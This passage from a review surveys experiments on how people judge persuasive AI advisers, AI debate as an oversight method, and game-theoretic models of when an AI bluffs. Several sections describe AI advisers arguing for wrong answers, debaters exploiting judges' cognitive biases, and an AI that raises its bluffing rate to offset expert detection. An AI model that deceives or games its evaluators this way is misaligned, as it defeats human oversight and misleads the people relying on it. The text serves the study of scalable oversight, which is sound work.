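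The dispute is about where such models come from. The human judgements stand, because people did read these answers and approve more of the wrong ones. But the critique changes what kind of sender they faced, because a model trained on a tenth of the passage often had very little information about the answer. The version that the critics tested before RLHF picked answer B 88.5% of the time, whatever the question. Arguments from a sender without information about the answer deserve no weight, however coherent they are.

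### Advisers that are always wrong

An evaluator who can't judge an argument might still judge the adviser by its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and were right about half the time. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer.

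Depending on the condition, the adviser was right on all of the first four questions ("helpful"), two of them ("mixed") or none ("unhelpful"). In every condition, it agreed with the participant's original answer on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two. It always disagreed on the fifth question, and the table shows how often participants chose the adviser's answer to that question in the end.

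| | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of own answer, feedback after each question | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of own answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure of own answer and right, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure of own answer and right, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from a third experiment, which randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to talk with the adviser or see only a one-line hint. People clearly learned from the adviser's record when they received feedback. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

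On a two-option question, an adviser known to be always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the evaluator can choose the opposite answer. The adviser disagreed with every evaluator on the last question, so evaluators would have kept their own answers whether they did the opposite of what it advised or ignored it. To distinguish these two responses, we would need to see what evaluators do when an adviser they know to be wrong agrees with them, since the best response would then be to switch answers.

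Four wrong answers are strong evidence against an adviser, though not proof that it is always wrong. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance that the next answer is right by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives 1/6, or 17%, after four failures and 83% after four successes. By this standard, the unsure participants, who followed the unhelpful adviser 61% of the time, were far too trusting. Their mistake did them little harm, because on the last question of that experiment the adviser was right for half of the participants regardless of its record, though they had no way of knowing this.

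The 67% should be read differently, because in the third experiment every adviser, including the helpful one, argued for a wrong answer on the last question. Everyone who followed the advice was therefore wrong, but most had made a reasonable bet. Participants were very sure of their original answers, yet across the experiments 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Combining that figure with the adviser's record gives a helpful adviser about an 80% chance of being right when it disagrees with a participant. The feedback had also just shown participants that two of their confident answers were wrong, which gave them good reason to doubt the next one. Only a participant who still trusted her confidence completely would have had reason to keep her answer.

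Without feedback, participants had no track record by which to judge the adviser. They couldn't learn much from how often it agreed with them either, since that was the same in every condition. They could still judge the quality of its arguments, and they did respond to it. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it on the early questions when it was arguing for the truth and 48% when it was not. Yet participants who had resisted false arguments were no more wary of the adviser on the last question. The participants in Bregolin and colleagues' experiment similarly used advice to answer a question but neglected what it implied about the adviser.

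Even with feedback, people were unsure why the adviser had failed. In the first experiment, they rated honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to argue for wrong answers (5.9) as almost equally likely explanations for the unhelpful adviser's behavior. This lack of strategic expertise could hurt them in other settings, because an adviser that makes honest errors may do better on an easier question, while one with a reason to mislead may not.

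### Human advisers, hints and flattery

Trust in the AI adviser started high but fell when participants received feedback on its errors. In a fourth experiment, 263 adults discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant and always received feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, 83% of those with the AI adopted its answer, compared with 50% of those with a human adviser. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of participants when its record was perfect and 55% when its record was mixed. Human advisers gained almost nothing from a good record, perhaps because they often explained even correct answers badly. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it.

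The adviser's words mattered as well as its track record. In the third experiment, when an AI had already made four errors, a hint alone persuaded 6% of participants, and a conversation persuaded 21%. Jones and colleagues also classified what advisers wrote, and found that those that used flattery in their opening message were more successful later, even after adjusting for how the participant had begun the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

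In all four experiments, the researchers chose which answer the AI adviser would defend, so the adviser could control only how it argued for that answer. They did not pay participants for accuracy, and five short chats give much less experience than months of use. Everyday experience with AI may explain why trust began high, but not why it was still 61% after four known failures.

### Does a false explanation give itself away?

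*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones. The deceptive explanations, which presented false claims as true or true claims as false, strengthened belief in misinformation and weakened belief in accurate information. Readers in this experiment therefore lacked the protection that weaker false arguments would have given them even without feedback. Readers who merely couldn't tell the two kinds of explanation apart would have given them equal weight, so these readers must have relied on features that favored the deceptive explanations.

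Jones and colleagues found that an AI adviser that disagreed with a participant was modestly more convincing when its answer was true. It succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. These figures pool the first and last questions on which the two disagreed, leaving out cases where the adviser's record was tied to whether it was now right. The gap grew with the participant's initial confidence, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%. One-line hints showed no such gap on the first question, so it seems that people who firmly held a correct belief could find the flaw in an argument when they had one to examine.

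That protection is weakest on questions people are unsure about, which are the ones they are most likely to ask an AI. Participants who rated their own knowledge of physics, logic or probability more highly were more often right at the start, but they were no harder to persuade.

The two findings conflict on whether falsehood helps or hinders persuasion, perhaps because the experiments differed in their claims or format. Neither experiment let the AI choose whether to deceive.

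### Confidence and detail

Wu and colleagues varied an AI's stated confidence while keeping its position the same. Their 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions, read an AI response, and judged again on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's wording was hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). Responses also contained either one key fact and one citation, or several of each and more statistics.

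Neutral wording moved beliefs an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position, compared with 13.2 for emphatic wording and 10.6 for hesitant wording. People were also more likely to change sides after a neutral response than after a hesitant one, but this was not true of emphatic responses. Readers who took the wording literally would have responded most to the emphatic version, so participants may have suspected that a very confident AI was overstating its case. The 2.4-point difference between neutral and emphatic wording is weak evidence of this, because the study compared each only with hesitant wording, not with each other.

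Longer lists of facts, figures and sources made people more likely to change sides. Language models can easily produce such lists, just as they can fluent explanations, so a list deserves little weight unless the reader checks it.

On the factual claims, the AI was always right, though participants didn't know this. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. It would have reached 100% if they had accepted every response. Part of the shortfall arose because participants misidentified which side the AI had taken, which happened in about 10% of all trials. But many understood the AI's position and kept a wrong answer anyway, even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy on these claims.

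The researchers assigned the wording without regard to how reliable the response was, so it carried no information. An evaluator who had known that would have ignored the tone and accepted the facts. The AI had no stake in what participants believed, so the study tests how people react to confidence, not whether they can infer why a sender expresses it.

### When an AI accuses someone of lying

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to unwelcome judgments from a confident AI. They asked 373 people to judge ten statements, half of them lies, about events such as surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline. A fictitious AI lie detector scored each statement from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants answered on the same scale. One group learned that the detector was right 89%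 of the time, and the other learned that it was right 54% of the time.

Participants' answers were on average 19.4 points more favourable to the speaker than the detector's score when it labelled a statement a lie, and 5.3 points less favourable when it labelled one true. The gap widened as the detector's confidence grew, especially for statements it labelled lies. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own skill at spotting lies and hesitate to accuse someone who may be innocent.

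But the result doesn't require any special aversion to confident accusations. Suppose a participant simply averages the detector's score with her own first impression, which leans towards believing the speaker at +14. If the score is −5, her answer is

(−5 + 14) / 2 = 4.5,

which is 9.5 points from the detector. If the score is −45, her answer is −15.5, which is 29.5 points away. She has moved further from the confident accusation although she gave both scores the same weight. She has also upheld the confident accusation and overturned the hesitant one. This rule reproduces both of the reported averages almost exactly, at 19.5 points for accusations and 5.5 for the rest. Other rules might fit as well, and the way to decide would be to count how often participants reversed the detector's verdict at each level of confidence.

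By the same arithmetic, people gave a weight of roughly 40% to the detector that was right 54% of the time and roughly 60% to the one that was right 89% of the time. People are poor at detecting lies unaided, so they should have relied almost entirely on the second detector. The first deserved almost no weight because it was hardly better than a coin toss.

Participants who used the better detector lost accuracy by adding their own judgement. Loconte and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lie. The better detector had an accuracy of 0.90, while the participants who used it had an accuracy of 0.76. The weaker detector had an accuracy of 0.54 and its users 0.57, which are too close to distinguish.

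Calling these rejections incorrect assumes that only accuracy matters. Someone who thinks a false accusation is worse than a missed lie should demand more evidence before accusing anyone, and the experiment set no payoffs that would rule out that preference. The detector had no stake in the verdict. Its stated confidence was random, so discounting that confidence was not a mistake, but discounting the verdict was if the goal was accuracy.

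### Too much trust or too little?

In each of these experiments, people adjusted their reliance on AI in the right direction for its reliability, but not far enough. They relied too much on the weak lie detector and on an adviser with four known failures, and too little on the strong detector and on an AI that was always right about the facts. Erlei and colleagues' market showed the same pattern. Neither general credulity nor general suspicion explains these results, because each would produce errors in the same direction in every experiment.

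In the persuasion experiments, a well-written argument can make people more likely to accept an AI's answers even when the answers are no more reliable, or when people know they are unreliable. None of the experiments varied what evaluators knew about the AI's stake in approval, so it remains unclear from them whether people discount an argument once they know its author gains from convincing them.

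A weak response to reliability also affects the sender's incentives. In the game with costly justifications, the evaluator's rejections limit bluffing. In Jones and colleagues' study, unsure participants who received no feedback accepted the final advice 90% of the time from an adviser that had always been right and 89% of the time from one that had always been wrong. An AI system that gained from acceptance would have lost almost nothing with these evaluators by always being wrong.

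## Does an opposing AI debater correct the evaluator's response?

If people are poor at discounting a persuasive AI system's claims, a second system that argues against the first might help them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems defend different answers to the same question and attack each other's arguments, and a person (the "judge" in this literature) decides which system is right. Each system earns a reward for winning.

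In three recent experiments, human evaluators judged AI senders with opposed goals. However, the researchers assigned each sender a side to defend, and none of the studies has a solved equilibrium.

### Why an opponent should help

The idea has an older basis in economics. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between informed senders can protect a receiver who has no strategic expertise. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, where a product has two features, a trusting user had an average gain of zero when the adviser reported whichever feature was good. We can add a rival to this example who gains if the user doesn't buy, and who may truthfully report one feature or stay silent.

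The rival reports a bad feature whenever there is one, so if the buyer hears only good news, she knows both features are good and buys. That is the one case in four where she gains from buying, so her average gain is 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, the same as if she had known both features herself. She doesn't have to ask why either adviser chose its fact, as she would with a single sender. Jin and colleagues found that people are not suspicious enough of what such a sender leaves out.

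The argument works because neither adviser can lie. If both could, one would always praise the product, the other would always condemn it, and the person they advise would learn nothing. Communication broke down in a similar way in Minozzi and Woon's experiment with two competing senders.

In a debate between language models, the evaluator can't check most of what she reads, but each debater can point out flaws in the other's case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. That helps her only if she can recognise sound refutations of lies and is convinced by them more often than by bogus refutations of true claims. She must also give both sides a fair hearing, regardless of who speaks first or longer, or a debater can win by exploiting her habits.

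A debater that could choose its side would do best to defend the truth if the truth wins more than half of all debates. That isn't enough for the evaluator, who in the running example should accept a winning answer only if such answers are right more than two thirds of the time.

### Claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited evaluators based on their existing beliefs. From 650 people surveyed in the United States, they chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Participants judged specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

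Each participant first gave an answer and a confidence rating. They then went through three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy, the "consultant", arguing a side that was right about half the time. Participants could ask questions in every round but had no access to the sources the AI systems cited, some of which were misinformation.

| Correct answers | Before consultant | After consultant | Before debate | After debate |
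|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |

Final accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with debate, though about two points of that gap existed before the AI systems made any arguments. The advantage was 15.2 points for participants with mainstream beliefs. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

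Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for participants with mainstream beliefs and for sceptics, but the groups responded differently to the consultant. Participants with mainstream beliefs gave up a correct answer 60% of the time when the consultant wrongly contradicted it, compared with 39% for sceptics. The gap was smaller when the consultant rightly contradicted a wrong answer, persuading 78% of the mainstream group and 72% of sceptics. Sceptics were therefore better at telling when the consultant was right. Perhaps people who distrust official health advice are also warier of a fluent AI, but the difference between the groups may be due to chance (p = 0.13).

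Debate mainly helped participants keep correct answers. Those with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a consultant and 8.6% of debates, as we would expect if an opponent exposes false arguments. Debate also made participants' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after sessions with a consultant.

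This comparison is flawed, however, because all 68 participants saw the consultant first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate group was therefore more practised and probably more careful. It was only slightly more accurate at the start, but careful people may also benefit more from a debate, so the format may not account for the full 10 points.

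### Unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used topics on which most people have weak opinions, such as bioprinting and supersonic aircraft. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the United States funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Participants were not experts, and each read one finished debate and could not ask questions.

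Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 others who talked to a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The two groups started 10 percentage points apart in accuracy, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A group that starts below 50% has more wrong answers to change than right ones, so even random switching would raise its accuracy. But 19 of the 23 people in the debate group who changed their answers went from wrong to right, compared with about 14 expected from random switching.

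Adding two more groups, who read the same kind of debate and answered before discussing it with anyone, gives a better estimate. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither rise was significant by itself. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, as 58 people corrected a wrong answer and 25 abandoned a right one. This 10-point gain is smaller than the 16 points in the headline result and closer to the 7 points that Rahman and colleagues found.

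Carro and colleagues also asked participants for their general view of each topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. In the group of 92, accuracy rose after debate from 20% to 44% among those with the wrong general view, and from 62% to 70% among those with the right one. Those with the wrong view improved more but still did worse than random guessing. People who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 points more than the others, though this difference may be due to chance.

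The debater arguing for the truth won 58.6% of the time. That is often enough to make honesty the better choice for a debater, but not often enough for the evaluator in the running example to act on every verdict. She could do better by acting only when she feels sure, since participants who reported a confidence of at least 75 after the debate were right 74% of the time.

Pooling opinions also helped somewhat. When the researchers combined individual verdicts into groups of three, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% if more confident people's votes counted for more. Discussion did not improve accuracy. After talking the debate over, one group's members became more confident, but their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

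### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with language models as judges and got quite different results. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from debate. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the wrong general view, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, whereas people with the wrong view improved.

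In Rahman and colleagues' study, copies of GPT-4o instructed to imitate the participants reached 78.5% after debates, better than the participants did. An AI judge may therefore do better or worse than people, depending on the model, the claims and its instructions. Neither study supports using one to predict how a human evaluator will respond.

### Debaters who exploit the evaluator's habits

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater can win by manipulation. For four detective stories with known culprits, they had language models accuse either the culprit or the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Each side described the scene, argued its case, then rebutted the other's. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. The participants knew only what the debaters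 told them about the story.

The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit one of four biases:

- **Anchoring**, the pull of whatever people hear first. The debater kept returning to the facts in its opening speech.
- **Verbosity bias**, a preference for longer answers. The debater used more words and added another supporting reason.
- **Fallacy oversight**, a failure to notice bad logic. The debater relied on one of seven fallacies, such as a false dilemma or a straw man.
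- **Pro-jargon bias**, a tendency to trust technical language. The debater used legal or forensic terms.

The accused was the culprit in half of the manipulated cases and the innocent suspect in the other half. Each case had two versions, which made 64 manipulated debates, and four more debates had no manipulation. Liu and colleagues tested every manipulated debate on six language models and kept only those that moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it.

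Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned 50 cents extra for naming the culprit.

| | People | Sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 72 | 71% |
| First speaker manipulates | 148 | 67% |
| Second speaker manipulates | 149 | 50% |

Liu and colleagues estimate that manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That is half the difference between the last two rows. The first row suggests that the tricks helped only the second speaker, but it is based on only 72 people. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7 to 11 points. None was statistically significant on its own, and there was no sign that one trick worked better than another.

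Manipulation did not lower overall accuracy. By the paper's counts, participants named the culprit about 51% of the time with or without it. Debaters used manipulation to support the truth as often as to oppose it, so its effects cancelled out. If only the debater accusing the innocent suspect had used it, accuracy would have dropped by roughly 9 points.

The opponent also had no chance to respond to the changes, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were. The opponent's speeches still answered the original version, so they never pointed out the fallacy or addressed the extra reason. The case for debate depends on opponents exposing such tricks, but the experiment shows how people respond when the opponent doesn't.

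Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but each story used only one order, with the true accusation first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories also differed in difficulty. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest. With only four stories, we can't separate the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty.

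### Did experience or awareness protect anyone?

Liu and colleagues asked participants about their experience of judging debates and taking part in them, and about their familiarity with detective puzzles and with the particular bias in their debate. Accuracy did not rise with any of these four measures. People who knew detective puzzles well were right less often than those who didn't (42% against 58%), but the difference was only just statistically significant and was one of several comparisons.

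Familiarity with the bias could hardly have improved accuracy, since the manipulated side was right half the time and distrusting it would have lost as many correct verdicts as it gained. A fairer test is whether people who knew about the bias were less likely to side with the manipulator, but their odds of doing so were the same as everyone else's. However, all four measures are self-reports, and someone who knows what verbosity bias is may not spot it in a speech about a stolen necklace.

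Participants rarely spotted the manipulation. In manipulated debates, 55% reported some bias, but so did 49% of those in unmanipulated debates. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side. These people sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Awareness may have protected them, or people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased, since they were asked after giving their verdicts.

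### Why the results differ

| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | COVID-19 claims | Science and technology | Detective stories |
| Evaluators could question the debaters | yes | no | no |
| Accuracy before debate | 63.2% | 48.5% | not measured |
| Accuracy after debate | 70.1% | 58.6% | about 51% |

Deliberate manipulation can't explain the low accuracy in the detective stories, because accuracy was just as low without it. The kind of dispute is a more likely explanation. If a debater denies that supersonic airliners existed, the opponent can point out that Concorde entered service in 1976. In the detective stories, both sides had to keep to the facts, so neither had a false statement to expose.

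In the story of the stolen necklace, for example, the true solution depends on the marks of pointed heels in a carpet, while the other side can point to a colonel's large coat pockets. Both clues are real, so the evaluator has to decide which one matters. Of the 34 evaluators who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. An opponent probably helps most when it can supply a fact that settles the question, as the rival does in the product example.

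Access to a source text also seems to matter. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues report that debate beat a single consultant when the debaters could draw on a text that the evaluator couldn't see, but did not consistently beat answering directly without such an advantage. Rahman and colleagues report that non-experts reached 88% accuracy in one study with a hidden text. But Liu and colleagues' debaters also had a story that the participants had not read, so access alone is not enough. Some of the earlier experiments also let debaters show the evaluator verified quotations, which provided checkable evidence in addition to cheap talk.

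There is less evidence that the debaters' skill explains the differences. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which more persuasive debaters made evaluators more accurate, presumably because the honest side benefited more. But their own debaters ran on a much newer model than GPT-4o, and the gains were still similar to those in the COVID-19 experiment.

Manipulation could still affect what debaters learn to do. Suppose a trick is worth 8.6 points in any debate and only the dishonest side uses it. The honest side would then win 61.5% of the COVID-19 debates, so debaters would still win more often by being honest. In the science debates the honest side would win 50.0%, so a debater would have no reason to prefer honesty. An honest debater could offset the advantage by using the same tricks, or perhaps by pointing them out, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

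They also told their debaters which tricks to use, so the experiment doesn't show whether debaters would learn such tricks through training. One study that Carro and colleagues cite suggests that they can. Its researchers trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker language model as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

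## Do experts respond more nearly as the theory predicts than lay people?

Game theory does not guarantee that experts are harder to fool than lay people or closer to the rational response, even though experts find mistakes that lay people miss. An AI system that has information about who is judging its work will adjust to that person, and the adjustment can cancel the whole benefit of an expert's knowledge.

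### An expert in the running example

Suppose the evaluator in the game with costly justifications is an expert who spots the flaw in a justified wrong answer with probability e. She never sees a flaw where there is none. The AI knows e, but not which flaws she will spot.

She rejects an answer if she finds a flaw in it, and accepts the other justified answers with probability a. A bluff then succeeds with probability (1 − e) × a. The AI will bluff on some wrong answers and not others only if this equals the 0.6 that a bluff costs, so

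a = 0.6 / (1 − e).

She is indifferent only if two thirds of the justified answers without a visible flaw are correct. If the AI bluffs on a fraction q of its wrong answers, that requires q × (1 − e) = 0.5, so

q = 0.5 / (1 − e).

| | Lay evaluator (e = 0) | e = 0.2 | e just below 0.4 | e above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the AI justifies | 50% | 62.5% | 83% | 0% |
| Justified answers without a visible flaw that she accepts | 60% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
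| Correct answers she accepts | 60% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answers she accepts | 30% | 37.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Her average payoff per answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An expert who spots one flaw in five approves more wrong answers than a lay evaluator does and earns no more. Her inspection makes the answers that pass it more reliable, but the AI bluffs more often until that extra reliability is gone. The AI gains because she accepts 75% of its correct answers, while a lay evaluator accepts 60%. Bluffing stops once she spots more than 40% of flaws, because a bluff then fails too often to be worthwhile even if she accepts every answer that looks sound.

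The result changes if the AI is tuned to lay evaluators and has no information that an expert is reading. It then bluffs on half of its wrong answers. Of 100 answers, the expert who spots one flaw in five sees no flaw in 50 correct ones and 20 wrong ones. She should accept all 70, because 71% of them are correct and her threshold is 2/3. She earns an average of 0.1 across the 100 answers, although she approves 40% of the wrong ones.

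We can't tell from error rates alone whether experts or lay people are nearer equilibrium. A false-positive rate of 40% can be the best an expert can do, and a rate of 30% can be exactly what equilibrium predicts for a lay person. We also need to know how often the AI bluffs and whether it has adjusted to its audience.

Theorists have found the same pattern in related models. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) study a sender that commits to a rule in advance and a receiver who sometimes detects lies. The sender lies more as detection improves, and while detection is weak, neither side's payoff changes. In the running example, a committed AI that labels answers "verified" at no cost can offset an expert who spots one flaw in five by raising its bluffing rate from 50% to 62.5%, and its labels still get 75 answers in 100 accepted. It can keep compensating until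 she spots half of the flaws, when it labels everything. Beyond a threshold of this kind, the receiver gains and the sender loses, according to an earlier version of the paper. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* analyses a sender whose message passes through an imperfect lie detector, and finds that lying first rises and then falls as the detector improves.

Human senders may not compensate so thoroughly. Samad ran a persuasion experiment with a device that flagged some false messages. In theory the senders should have lied more to compensate, but they didn't, possibly because they disliked lying. The receivers' actions rose with the probability they should have assigned to the good outcome, as a rational receiver's would. An expert facing senders like these keeps the benefit of her knowledge. A language model retrained on experts' approval might compensate more than these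 senders did.

### Lobbyists

Experiments with professionals have human evaluators and a solved equilibrium, but their senders are also human, not AI systems. These experiments are all old, and few involve signals. The closest to the running example is *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment* (Potters and van Winden, 2000), which used 142 students and 30 public-affairs professionals.

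The sender sees whether a disk is black (one chance in three) or white, and may pay to send a message. The receiver then chooses between two actions, and the sender always prefers the second. The receiver gains 1 guilder from the second action if the disk is black and loses 2 if it is white, so she should choose it only if she thinks the probability of black is above 2/3. The evaluator in the running example has the same payoffs.

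In the equilibrium that survives the refinements, senders always send a message when the disk is black and bluff a quarter of the time when it is white. As in the running example, the cost of a message changes only the receiver's behaviour. She should act on 25% of messages in the treatment where a message costs a quarter of what a successful bluff earns, and on 75% in the treatment where it costs three quarters.

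| | Equilibrium | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low message cost** | | | |
| Messages sent when the disk is white | 25% | 55% | 52% |
| Messages sent when the disk is black | 100% | 69% | 83% |
| Chance that a message means black | 67% | 39% | 45% |
| Messages the receiver acts on | 25% | 27% | 27% |
| **High message cost** | | | |
| Messages sent when the disk is white | 25% | 37% | 34% |
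| Messages sent when the disk is black | 100% | 71% | 93% |
| Chance that a message means black | 67% | 49% | 58% |
| Messages the receiver acts on | 75% | 50% | 65% |

The chances that a message means black follow from the average sending rates and the one-in-three odds. Receivers trusted costly messages more, as the theory predicts, though students' trust rose less than predicted. Senders departed further from the theory. They bluffed much more often than the equilibrium predicts, and they bluffed less when bluffing cost more, although the equilibrium rate doesn't change with the cost.

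Senders bluffed so often that the chance that a message meant black was below 2/3 in every group, so a receiver who knew how senders behaved should have ignored every message. At the low cost, both students and professionals instead acted on almost exactly the share of messages that equilibrium predicts.

Potters and van Winden found no sign that professionals were better receivers than students. The professionals were no closer to the predictions, did not respond more strongly to messages and did not earn more. Their 65% in the last row, against the students' 50%, is weak evidence of an advantage, because only five professionals played the receiver at the high cost and one of them chose the sender's favourite action in all ten rounds, whether or not the sender sent a message. Without that person, the figure is 57%.

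Professional senders came somewhat closer to equilibrium than students did, mainly because they were more willing to pay for a message when the disk was black, but the evidence is weak. Three of the 15 professional senders always sent a message when the disk was black and never when it was white, in keeping with the lobbyists' rule against misinforming people. Most of the differences between professionals and students disappear when these three are excluded. An earlier working paper, *The performance of professionals and students in an experimental study of lobbying*, reported no significant or systematic differences.

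Professional experience might not have helped the receivers because a lobbyist's job is to persuade, not to judge other people's attempts at persuasion. For this reason, Potters and van Winden expected differences mainly among senders. An experiment with civil servants who hear from lobbyists every week would have been a better test of expert evaluators.

### Managers and planners

In planned economies, a firm that produced a lot one year could expect a higher target the next, so a productive firm had reason to hide its productivity. *Gaming against managers in incentive systems* (Cooper, Kagel and colleagues, 1999) turned this into a signalling game and compared Chinese students with managers who knew the situation from their work. The firm knows whether its productivity is high or low and chooses an output. The planner, who is the evaluator here, sees the output and sets an easy or a tough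 contract. In each pure-strategy equilibrium, both types of firm produce the same modest amount, so the planner learns nothing about a firm's productivity from its output.

These details come from a review by Fréchette (2014), *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*. Participants played 36 games and swapped roles after every six, so everyone both sent and judged signals. At first, productive firms mostly chose the output that would have been best if planners did not react to it. With experience, more of them hid their productivity, but a sizeable share still had not learned to in the last 12 games. Paying students five times as much made them play more strategically at the start, but it made no difference by the end and never affected how they played as planners.

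Participants saw neutral labels in some sessions and explicit references to productive firms and to easy and tough contracts in others. The explicit wording had no effect on students playing firms. It helped students playing planners avoid mistakes, but only at the standard rate of pay. It affected managers in both roles. Those playing firms hid their productivity more often in later rounds. Those playing planners distinguished more sharply between low and high outputs when they set targets, which gave productive firms a stronger reason to hide their productivity.

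Familiar wording therefore brought managers closer to equilibrium, but the two groups otherwise behaved similarly. The managers seem to have had strategic knowledge that they used only in situations they recognised. If evaluators of AI are similar, an expert who easily sees through a supplier's sales pitch may not be as suspicious of a coding agent's explanation, because it doesn't remind her of a pitch.

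### Habits from work

Fréchette reviews 13 papers that gave students and professionals the same laboratory tasks. In nine of them, the professionals responded to the incentives much as students did. Where the groups differed, the students' behavior was more often the closer to what the theory predicts.

He suggests that they bring habits from work that don't fit the experiment. In one study, nine experienced wool buyers and nine students bid in auctions where the price fell sharply during each session. Seven of the nine buyers said afterwards that they had not noticed the fall. Real lots of wool differ in quality, so buyers learn to disregard price differences within a day. The wool in the experiment was all the same, and the students, who had no such habit, made much more money.

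An expert who judges AI answers could make the same kind of mistake. A senior lawyer may have learned that a well-organised memo usually comes from a careful colleague. A language model's wrong memos can be just as well organised as its right ones, so her experience would mislead her. No experiment described here tests this directly, but the reasoning is the same as for the wool buyers' error.

Other results in the review are mixed. Traders from the Chicago Board of Trade played a game in which people must combine a private clue with what they can infer from others' choices. They were slightly less Bayesian than students and earned about the same. But the traders' choices, unlike the students', did not depend on whether the game involved gains or losses.

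Professionals also have trouble randomising, and equilibrium often requires an evaluator to choose at random which of several identical-looking signals to accept. Footballers must vary the direction of their penalty kicks unpredictably, and one study found that professional players came close to the theoretical prediction in the laboratory. A later analysis of the same data found that students in the study had come closer in some respects. Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, concluded that professionals were probably unable to transfer their skill at randomising to an unfamiliar task.

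Students are also a poor stand-in for lay people. *Testing the Waters* compared nearly all the undergraduates of one university with a representative sample of Americans and with online workers, and found that the non-students behaved more noisily. Fréchette describes a study in which students were closer than other adults to the standard predictions in every game except an auction, though he suspects that some of the other adults misunderstood the instructions. If students are closer to the predictions than most people, professionals who only match students could still be closer than the general public.

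### Doctors with an honest AI

In studies of doctors, the sender is an AI system rather than a human, but it has no stake in whether the doctor follows its advice. These studies therefore test whether experts combine two sources of evidence correctly, not how they respond to strategic signals. Some compare the doctors with a rational benchmark.

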